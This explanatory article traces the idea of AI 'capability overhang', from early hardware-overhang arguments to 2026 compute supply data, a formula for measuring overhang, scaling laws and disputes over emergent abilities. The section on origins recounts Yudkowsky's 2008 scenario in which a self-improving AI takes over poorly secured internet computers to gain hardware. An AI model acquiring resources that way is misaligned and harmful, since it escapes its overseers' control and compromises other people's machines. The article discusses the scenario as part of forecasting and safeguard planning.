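# Capability overhang in AI: how hardware can outrun preparation, and how the idea is used to manage risk

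## What capability overhang means and where the idea came from

A capability overhang is a gap between what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do now and what they could soon do with means that already exist. Suppose that a laboratory trains a new model every few months, each somewhat better than the last at finding flaws in other people's software. The safety staff have decided that once a model can break into well-defended networks on its own, the laboratory will need tighter security around the model and filters on what users can ask of it. Based on past progress, they expect this to happen in a little over a year, and they have scheduled the safeguards to match. Then a new data centre opens with ten times as many chips. The laboratory trains its next model on all of them, and tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks on its own, while the safeguards are still a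 year away. The improvement required no new ideas and was available as soon as the data centre was finished, but the staff had not planned for it.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI model. People usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A model is a very long list of numbers. In a training run, a computer processes a large amount of text or other data and gradually adjusts those numbers to improve the model's output. Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer.

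Training a model takes a large amount of computation once, while each later use of it, called inference, takes a small amount. When training ends, the laboratory can use the same chips for inference. If training used 100,000 chips and one copy of the finished model needs ten, those chips can run 10,000 copies at once.

AI progress doesn't depend on chips alone, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less calculation. Effective compute measures both kinds of progress together by multiplying them. If a laboratory uses four times the compute of its previous run, and its algorithms get three times as much out of each operation, its effective compute has risen twelvefold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation of AI systems speeding up AI research, assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute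 and half from better software. Software here includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), the tools around a model and techniques applied at inference. The even split is assumed rather than measured, but if the halves are equal factors, every tenfold rise in compute came with a tenfold gain from software, for a hundredfold rise in effective compute.

Writers on overhang mostly think in orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten. A factor alone does not tell a laboratory how much warning it has lost. For that one also needs the pace that people had got used to. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, a sudden extra tenfold brings next year's model forward by a year, which is roughly what happened to the imaginary laboratory. Had it been growing a hundredfold a year, the same data centre would have cost the staff six months. (This treats ability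 as rising smoothly with effective compute, which is an approximation.)

### Three gaps under one name

An overhang consists of an unused means of improvement, an event that releases it, and people who are not ready. Unreadiness is part of the definition because many organisations keep spare capacity and come to no harm when they use it. If the laboratory could have put its safeguards in place within a week, the new data centre would simply have been good news.

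People now use "overhang" for three different gaps. In a hardware overhang, the untapped resource is computing hardware: chips that are busy with other work, chips that a laboratory could quickly buy, or chips that current algorithms use inefficiently. A bigger training run or a better algorithm can put this hardware to use. Hardware overhang comes up in arguments about building data centres, sudden jumps in capability between models, and whether pausing development would cause problems later.

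Latent ability is something an existing model can do with the right tools, prompting or extra inference, but which testing has not yet shown. A user may unlock it just by discovering a trick by chance. It is mainly a problem for the people who test models and must decide how much to trust earlier results. Anyone who sets a safety margin, a distance between tested ability and the level that calls for stronger safeguards, has to allow for latent ability and hardware overhang together.

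The adoption gap is the difference between what models can do and what people and firms use them for. Closing it requires changes to habits, contracts and job descriptions, but not to the models. The gap matters a great deal for productivity, employment and schooling, but much less for whether the next model will outrun its safeguards.

### Spare machines for a human-level mind

The phrase "hardware overhang" appears as early as *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself would probably do so too fast for people to keep up. One passage describes a system on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that the changes already on its list will take fifty years. The system then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or legally rents a bigger cluster, and runs the same algorithm on more hardware.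 Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make such a system improve only ten times faster. Even so, fifty years of work would take five, and each later improvement to the code would take effect across 10,000 times as much hardware.

The post also applied the word to less obvious reserves. One was experimental data that scientists might already have but had not used well. Another was processor speed. Processors of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, whereas a neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so a computer might think far faster than a person if somebody knew how to program it for thought. This argument relied on a suspicion that the brain's parallel structure mostly makes up for slow neurons. A commenter disagreed and compared the brain to a graphics processor. That comparison has held up better, since today's large models run on graphics processors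 and similar chips that do many calculations at once. But those models also write much faster than any person, so the post's guess about speed was reasonable.

At an academic conference in Munich, Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered what would follow if software were the last missing piece of human-level AI. (A "singularity" here is a runaway acceleration of progress driven by AI.) In a blog post the day after the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg explained that hardware would by then have improved well past what one such AI needs, so its owners could immediately run many copies of it, or faster and bigger versions. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the same point about speed and added that most AI researchers of the day suspected software was the bottleneck.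 A 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, used the variant "computing overhang".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom fitted these reserves into a more general model in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance, as when a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines, or when an AI has yet to read the internet and can do so quickly. Bostrom concluded that going from human-level AI to something radically smarter would more likely take minutes to years than decades or centuries, though a slow transition remained possible.

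*Superintelligence 27*, a later guide in the same series, summarises Bostrom's argument that faster hardware progress is bad on balance, at least for someone who gives no special weight to the people alive now. He argued that it means a larger overhang when human-level AI arrives, which leaves less opportunity to respond during the transition and less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI can reach. It also gives small projects, which may care less about safety, a better chance of building human-level AI.

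Readers in the group asked why the reserves would still be unused when AI reached human level. An AI that learned to read before then would already have read most of the internet, and a project that found hardware cheap and helpful would already have bought plenty of it. One reader suggested that the ability to use a reserve might arrive all at once, but acknowledged that this would need a separate explanation, which the overhang doesn't provide. Another possibility was that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources its makers never had. That might transform a small, poorly funded project, but hardly one with a government's budget.

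Events have supported the objectors' view about reading, since developers trained language models on enormous quantities of internet text long before any model came near human level across all kinds of tasks. Their view about hardware is harder to judge, because the amount a laboratory could use keeps growing as companies build more.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the clearest statement of this older idea. It defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. As soon as there is one such system, there are probably many. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI stays rare for a while because few can afford to run it.

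### Undiscovered abilities and unused ones

All of these writers had in mind an AI that did not yet exist, but the term was later applied to existing large language models. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "has a capability overhang", as GPT-3 had before it, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog. Clark claimed that neither OpenAI nor the firms deploying GPT-4 knew everything it could do, that people would find out together over the following years, and that until then nobody would know all the ways it could be misused. This kind of overhang consists of abilities that a model already has when it is released but that people don't yet know about. It does not depend on changes in chips or algorithms.

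Some writers go from there to the adoption gap, the difference between what AI can do and what most people do with it. The newsletter *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, presenting a Wall Street Journal column, describes how users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found a way to make it produce finished programs without human intervention. Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, called the discovery a great example of capability overhang. It fits Clark's sense of the term, because the ability was there and nobody had noticed. But the newsletter introduces the story as one about the adoption gap, which is different because it can remain even after thousands of programmers know a technique, if most offices have never heard of it.

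By the spring of 2026, the term could be used in its adoption sense alone. In the Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026), David Timis used it for a period in which models can carry out complex tasks but businesses, schools and regulators lack the safeguards and plans to use them. Timis compared AI to the computer, whose effects the economist Robert Solow could not find in the productivity statistics of 1987; on Timis's account, organisations took fifteen years to catch up. The harms in the essay are also social, such as firms quietly ceasing to hire juniors and students letting a machine do the difficult work they would have learned from.

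The essay digresses when it cites a forecast that gives a 14% probability to an "extremely rapid acceleration" of AI and compares this with an aircraft that has a 14% chance of crashing. Rapid acceleration is not equivalent to a crash. It is also different from an adoption gap, which is about how slowly people take up AI's abilities, although faster growth in those abilities would certainly widen the gap.

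Two widely read newsletters published essays on overhangs within three days of each other in September 2026. Mollick's essay, "The Overhang", had a subtitle about using one's "deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste, and agency", which are all qualities of the user. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, discussed the idea in terms of business strategy. He was responding to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the frontier, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Thompson thought the safety motive was sincere but rejected the philosophy behind it, and pointed out that a slower pace would also suit the companies. Their models had improved so quickly that several overhangs had formed, including the capability overhang, and slower improvement would give the companies time to reduce them.

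The two meanings of "overhang" can lead to opposite policy conclusions, so a conclusion about one may be wrong for the other. Slower progress in models narrows the adoption gap because users get time to catch up. But it may increase the hardware overhang if chips pile up while training runs stall. How much that would happen is central to a long-running dispute about pausing AI.

### The quarrel over the word

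Specialists had noticed confusion over the term well before the newsletters appeared. By April 2023, the forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* was recommending that people avoid the term or define it every time. Its author had seen researchers use several definitions, and had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this concept was useless because arbitrarily good methods could train a human-level AI on very little hardware, so a claim about hardware means nothing until somebody specifies the methods. Forecasts depend on how much hardware a laboratory uses now and how much it could use if it wanted to.

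One commenter tried to defend the rejected meaning by treating it as a probability, the chance that researchers are one or a few easy insights away from building human-level AI with far less compute than today's largest training runs use. The commenter admitted that this is still fuzzy, since nobody can tell how long an insight will take. Another commenter listed seven things they used the word for, including the chance of a breakthrough by "a couple hackers in a garage" and the difference between the compute needed to build an AI and the compute needed to run it, and then agreed that people should define the word.

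*Taboo “compute overhang”* proposes that, if the term must have one official meaning, compute overhang should be greater the more developers can enlarge their biggest training runs at short notice. AI Impacts' definition instead concerns running AI systems and does not mention training. A laboratory can therefore have an overhang under one definition but not the other. For example, a laboratory that trains its model on every chip it can get cannot quickly enlarge its training run, so it has no overhang by the forum post's definition. But when the run ends, it can use those chips to run thousands of copies of the model, and if the model is powerful, that is the situation AI Impacts described.

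The adjective before "overhang" also causes confusion. When hardware is plentiful but good algorithms are lacking, the older convention is to name the overhang after what is plentiful, making it a "hardware overhang". Some writers have called the same situation an "algorithmic overhang" because algorithms are the bottleneck. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees both terms will naturally assume they mean opposite things. One suggested replacement, "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang", is unambiguous.

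### Before and after human-level AI

Part of the confusion over "overhang" comes from a change in what people were trying to predict. Bostrom's discussion of fast and slow transitions began at the point where human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), already exists. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later argued for a more gradual transition in which the acceleration starts before AGI. "Overhang" could then refer to the years before AGI or the years after it, and a commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed splitting the term accordingly.

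A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that researchers could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before they have scaled training runs to the largest size they could reach at short notice. The commenter saw two ways the world might already be in that position. Present methods, with obvious adjustments, might be enough for AGI at a cost below that of a Manhattan Project. Or present methods might fall short, but researchers might be within reach of important insights that would put them in the same position.

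A post-AGI overhang is the difference in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design found later, when both use the same amount of training compute. The first AGI will probably be a wasteful design, and with AI systems helping in the research, people might soon find a much better one. The commenter thought it follows quite directly from this definition that the sooner AGI arrives, the smaller the overhang will be, presumably because less compute will have gone into the first AGI and a better design would have less to work with.

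The laboratory with the new data centre faces its problem before AGI. Its model could break into a network without matching a person at everything. Its staff still do the research, so they can count the chips on order and put safeguards in place earlier. In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios, the improvement comes after AGI and largely from the AI itself, and people could have only minutes to prepare.

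## How computing capacity gets ahead of its use

The amount of compute in existence depends on how chips perform for their price, how many chips factories make, how much buyers spend, and how soon builders finish data centres. Most of the figures below come from the research group Epoch AI, which usually measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. Nvidia's newer GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

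### Chips, money and buildings

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. But performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200.

Buyers have also spent more each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending at the biggest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year. If their spending on chips rose at the same rate, the computing power sold would grow about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). Quarterly sales of computing power have grown at that rate since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Growth may since have slowed a little further, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of this, and a lull before Nvidia's next generation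 of chips could explain the dip.

The number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more work. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The total computing power shipped doubled, because more of the chips were powerful models. These figures cover only one supplier in one quarter, so they don't establish a trend.

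A handful of firms provide most of the money. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% above a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. These four firms and Oracle have committed to spending more than $3 trillion over the coming years, according to *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for over $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The sums cover leases, buildings and energy as well as equipment, so they can't be converted directly into a number of chips.

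Data centres add capacity in large steps. A gigawatt site, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, and for much of that time it can't run anything. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had no working capacity in late June 2025, 130,000 H100-equivalents by the end of September, 250,000 by Christmas and 510,000 the following May, with about a million forecast for November 2026. Meta's Hyperion site was due to go from nothing running at the start of December 2026 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents thirteen months later. The largest known site now is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million.

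Despite this growth in supply, unused chips have not become widespread. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than chip sales have grown lately. OpenAI and Anthropic have been acquiring compute faster than the industry as a whole. Developers have also trained for longer, with training time growing by a factor of about 1.4 each year on Epoch AI's estimate.

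Both trends have limits. Training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and the largest may reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI illustrates the limit on market share with a simple example. If OpenAI and Anthropic held a fifth of the world's AI compute and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

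An individual developer builds up a hardware overhang when it gains chips faster than it enlarges its biggest training run. The world as a whole does not have an ever-growing surplus of computing capacity.

### Measuring the overhang

The size of a developer's hardware overhang is

hardware overhang = log10(C_available / C_used)

C_used is the compute of the largest training run so far, either the developer's own or, if the question is about the whole field, anyone's. C_available is the compute the developer could gather for one run within a stated time. The logarithm converts the ratio to orders of magnitude. An overhang of 1 means the developer could train with ten times the compute of the largest run so far, and an overhang of 0 means it could only match that run.

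Suppose a developer could put 200,000 chips on one run for ninety days, but its largest run so far used 20,000 of the same chips for forty-five days. That run took 5%, or one-twentieth, of the computing capacity the developer had available, so the overhang is log10(20), or about 1.3 orders of magnitude. If the largest runs normally grow fivefold a year, the overhang equals about 22 months of growth.

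Then a new data centre opens with another 400,000 chips. The available compute triples, the old run's share of it falls to less than 2%, and the overhang rises to 1.8. The increase equals another eight months of normal growth, but the developer's best model is only as capable as before. If the developer then trains a model using all of its compute, the overhang falls to zero. How much more capable that model would be depends on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it.

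The stated time limits both how many chips the developer can collect and how long it can run them. If the run has to start next week, the developer can use only the chips it already controls. With a few months' notice it can rent more, or install chips that have left the factory but aren't working yet. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, and Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million of them were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. With two years' notice the developer can have a new site built.

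OpenAI is a rough real example. It had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). During 2025 it used about half of its compute for research and training and half for serving customers. The largest training run publicly known by mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok 4 is a model from SpaceXAI (then called xAI). The table uses the compute of that run as C_used, and an assumed training speed of a fifth of the chips' rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

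| Length of run | Overhang using research and training chips only | Overhang using all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90 days | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 270 days | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The same company on the same day could have had enough compute for a training run nearly twice as large as Grok 4's or about thirty times as large. Most of that difference comes from the length of the run. Counting the chips that serve customers doubles the total, which always adds 0.3 orders of magnitude.

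These figures are probably too high. Developers rarely publish their training compute now, so somebody may have trained a larger model than Grok 4 without saying so. The table also treats OpenAI's chips as one machine, although they are spread across many sites. The world's largest single site at the time had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. If a run had to fit on a site of that size, the overhang would be about 0.6 lower than in the right-hand column. Developers can train across several sites, but it is harder.

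Even the middle column includes chips used for other work. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final training of models it released. A developer could postpone such experiments to free chips for one very large run, but it would then learn less about how to do the next one.

The formula has no single correct time, but for planning safeguards, a sensible choice is the time it takes to put them in place. A laboratory that needs six months to tighten its security should estimate how large a run it could complete in that time. A longer period gives a larger and less certain figure, since the laboratory will probably have more chips by then. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and another year at that pace would add 0.6 to its overhang if its largest run stayed the same.

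### The shortage of 2026

Many buyers can't get enough compute, so it may seem odd to talk about a reserve of it. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla compared the supply of model output with the demand for it in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* They measured both in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. Their supply estimate covered the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. They calculated how fast those chips could produce text if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and adjusted the calculation to fit 111 measured runs of a closely related model.

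The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second when answering fairly short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests that arise when a model works through a large programming task. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that this capacity was growing about 3.4 times a year. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers. If both rates continued, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year.

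The supply estimate rests on better evidence than the demand estimate. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those token counts are, and a token from a small model takes much less compute than one from Kimi K2.6. Prices also changed during the period, which affects how much people use. And at the end of 2025 the Blackwell chips could still have produced all the world's tokens, provided the requests weren't too long. The analysis is therefore stronger as a warning of a coming shortage than as proof that the world had already run short. Capacity has since grown faster than predicted, at least for long tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to serve models doing such work had risen 4.6-fold in a year, still well short of tenfold, although raw compute had risen only 2.6-fold.

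Prices and rationing are more direct evidence of a shortage. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic lowered customers' usage limits at busy times, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers held up by usage limits and outages. Data-centre space was also scarce, with only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets vacant in the first half of 2026 despite record construction, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

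By the autumn, builders were also having trouble. At least 47 large data-centre projects in the United States had been delayed, withdrawn or refused during 2026, according to a Financial Times story cited in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). The causes included a lack of power, slow permits and difficulty raising money. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 23.6% in a week. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

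Money seemed less of a problem in August. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors had put up for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue took off, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But that financing depended on promises from Broadcom and Google to cover part of the losses if the companies leasing the equipment and buildings stopped paying. Builders without such backers have a harder time raising money. The Financial Times found that AI companies in a hurry had turned to some firms with little experience. Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with one supplier, Nscale, if Nscale fails to finance or deliver a site in West Virginia.

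Both accounts can be right, because the best-connected developers may still be able to borrow while weaker suppliers struggle. Delays mean C_available grows more slowly than announcements suggest, but they don't reduce the compute developers already have.

### Taking chips from customers

The chips that serve customers can also train models, so a laboratory can have too few chips to meet customer demand and still have a reserve for training. For a much larger training run, it could raise prices or tighten usage limits and give the freed chips to its researchers. To outsiders, it would appear short of computing capacity both before and after the change.

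Strong demand can even enlarge the reserve. Revenue from customers gives developers a reason to acquire more chips and lenders a reason to help pay for them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, so one that overestimates demand will have spare chips without taking any from customers.

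The smaller the share of its chips a developer already uses for research, the more it gains by reassigning the rest. If half already do research, moving the other half doubles the research compute and adds 0.3 orders of magnitude to the overhang, equal to about five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. If 90% of the chips were serving customers, moving them all would add one order of magnitude, or about 17 months. A boom in demand could therefore make the reserve much larger if developers used most of their new chips to serve customers. Outsiders would need up-to-date figures on how companies divide their compute to know whether this was happening.

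In practice a developer can't move all of these chips to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer AI developers' models through their own cloud services, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the developer may be unable to switch the chips behind those services to research. Including or excluding the chips behind these services changes the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by roughly 10–25%. An estimate of C_available should exclude any that the developer doesn't control.

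The revenue lost by turning customers away is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic has agreed to lease its new TPU systems for five years, and investors have lent against those payments. It might manage a month of reduced service, but nine months without customers would cut off much of the income that pays for the chips. The loss may also be growing. The blog post *why compute might get 10x more expensive* notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold in a year, while laboratories' compute triples. If the share of chips serving customers stayed the same, each of those chips would bring in more than three times as much as a year earlier. A company would then need a very good reason to divert them from customers, such as a belief that a rival was about to train something far better. A government that took over a laboratory in an emergency might care less about the lost revenue.

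The reasoning is weakest when it treats all the world's chips as one reserve. The five laboratories with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems for social media and advertising, smaller companies' models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. A laboratory can't simply take over those chips. OpenAI rents most of its own chips on long-term contracts, and if other customers do the same, few chips become free in any month.

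With enough money, though, a developer can sometimes get many chips at once. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025, and about half of SpaceXAI's. The deal gave Anthropic more compute to train with and left SpaceXAI with less, without adding to the world's supply of chips.

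## How a larger training run can produce an unplanned jump

A developer with enough chips for a training run twenty times the size of its last one can estimate fairly closely how well the new model will predict text. It is much harder to estimate what the model will be able to do with that skill, and most surprises come from this difficulty.

### From compute to prediction error

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

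Loss falls as compute grows, along a curve that researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−b)

C is the compute used in the training run, and L(C) is the loss of the finished model. L0 is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because some of the text is unpredictable, such as the name a novelist will give the next character. More compute can reduce the rest of the loss, a × C^(−b). The constant a is the size of that part when C equals 1, and b determines how fast it shrinks as C grows.

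Researchers find the constants by training many smaller models and fitting the curve to the results. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using separate terms for model size and the amount of data. Their figures imply an L0 of about 1.7 and a b of about 0.15 if a developer balances the two well. For the large model they trained to test the formula, the removable part of the loss is about 0.25.

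Suppose a developer's last model had that loss, and count compute in multiples of its training run, so that a is 0.25. A run ten times as large then gives:

L(1) = 1.7 + 0.25 = 1.95

L(10) = 1.7 + 0.25 × 10^(−0.15) = 1.7 + 0.177 = 1.877

The removable part of the loss has shrunk by 29%, but the total loss has fallen by less than 4%. The old model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14.2%, and the new one gives it 15.3%. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes another 29% of the removable part that is left, so halving that part takes about a hundredfold increase. The curve has no sudden drops. A developer that makes a much bigger run than usual moves further along the curve in one step and reaches the loss it gives for that amount of compute.

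### From prediction error to finished tasks

People care about whether a model can finish a task, and many tasks take many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt, its chance of finishing a task of n steps is p^n. For example, if breaking into a well-defended network takes fifty steps, the model's chance of success is p^50.

| Success on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
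|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 93% | 48% | 3% |
| 96% | 66% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 93% adds about two percentage points to the success rate on the whole fifty-step task, while raising it from 96% to 99% adds more than 47. A laboratory that recorded only whether its models got into the network would see almost no successes for a long time, and then a model that usually succeeded.

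Real systems behave somewhat like this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. The best models at the time succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. The formula exaggerates the effect, though, because an agent can often notice a mistake and try again.

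A bigger problem with going straight from the scaling law to the table is that the law doesn't determine how quickly success on each step improves. If the error rate fell in proportion to the removable loss, a run with ten times the compute would cut it from 10% to about 7%, and success on the fifty-step task would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. At that rate, raising per-step success from 90% to 99% would take almost seven orders of magnitude more compute, far more than any developer has in reserve.

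One larger run can therefore produce the whole jump only if mistakes on the task fall much faster than average loss. This can happen because the average covers all kinds of text, and only a little of that text relates to breaking into networks. Later stages of training also target the mistakes directly. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards successful attempts, which can improve particular abilities without much change in how well the model predicts ordinary text.

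### Why the staff didn't see it coming

If the laboratory's new model breaks into the network a year earlier than expected, the reason may simply be that its training run was a bigger step up in compute than usual. A run with twenty times the compute of the previous one covers nearly two years of normal growth. Staff who extrapolated from compute might therefore have predicted the timing correctly, even though those who extrapolated by date would be wrong.

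Alternatively, the laboratory's test may have concealed gradual progress. Success rates of 0.5% and 3% on a hard task both look like failure, especially if the testers made only twenty attempts. Recording how far each attempt got would have shown that the models were approaching success. A test can hide progress in this way even when training runs grow at their normal pace.

Or perhaps nobody had forecast that ability. The laboratory might have accurately predicted the model's loss and its score on programming exams without considering network intrusions. In that case the surprise reveals a gap in the planning and is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

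These causes often occur together, and a larger run makes a bad test or a missing forecast matter more because the model's capabilities change more between tests. But only the unusually large run draws on a hardware overhang. To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs the compute used in the new and previous runs, a finer score for the older models, and any predictions the developer wrote down beforehand.

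### Forecasts from smaller runs

OpenAI published an early example of such predictions in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It forecast GPT-4's final loss very accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, it also predicted fairly well how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, though it left out the hardest problems and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Earlier models had got worse as they grew on a test of whether models judge a bet by its outcome instead of by the odds, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

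By then researchers were already arguing about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

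Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often looked sharp because of how the tests were scored. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they counted how many digits the models got wrong, the same arithmetic results improved smoothly. They found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

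This argument is a good reason to use finer scores when forecasting. The jump can still be harmful, because a break-in does no damage until its last step succeeds, and then it may do a great deal.

Later work showed that scoring doesn't explain everything. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer and a larger group reported in 2024 that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers listed.

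Forecasting methods have improved as well. Meta forecast the score of its largest Llama 3 model on a science exam by first using compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then using that loss to predict the score. The forecast extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. Charlie Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), studied abilities that smaller models don't yet show. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the pattern to estimate when it would appear without the extra training. In the best cases, this worked for models with up to four times as much compute. The largest runs normally grow by more than that in a year, and a developer with an overhang of 1.3 orders of magnitude could increase compute about twentyfold in one run.

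### Longer tasks and the METR update

METR measures progress with tasks that people have also done. It rates each task by how long a person with the right expertise needs to complete it. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is called the model's 50% time horizon.

The horizon has grown faster over time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the long-run doubling time at about 210 days, falling to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in RL might bring much faster progress. Developers greatly increased RL and completed several training runs that Greenblatt judged much bigger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump followed. This is some of the best evidence that a bigger run does not automatically produce such a jump.

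In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements of abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D). The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

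A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. A laboratory that needs a year to prepare safeguards would have to plan for tasks ten times as long, even if progress stayed on trend.

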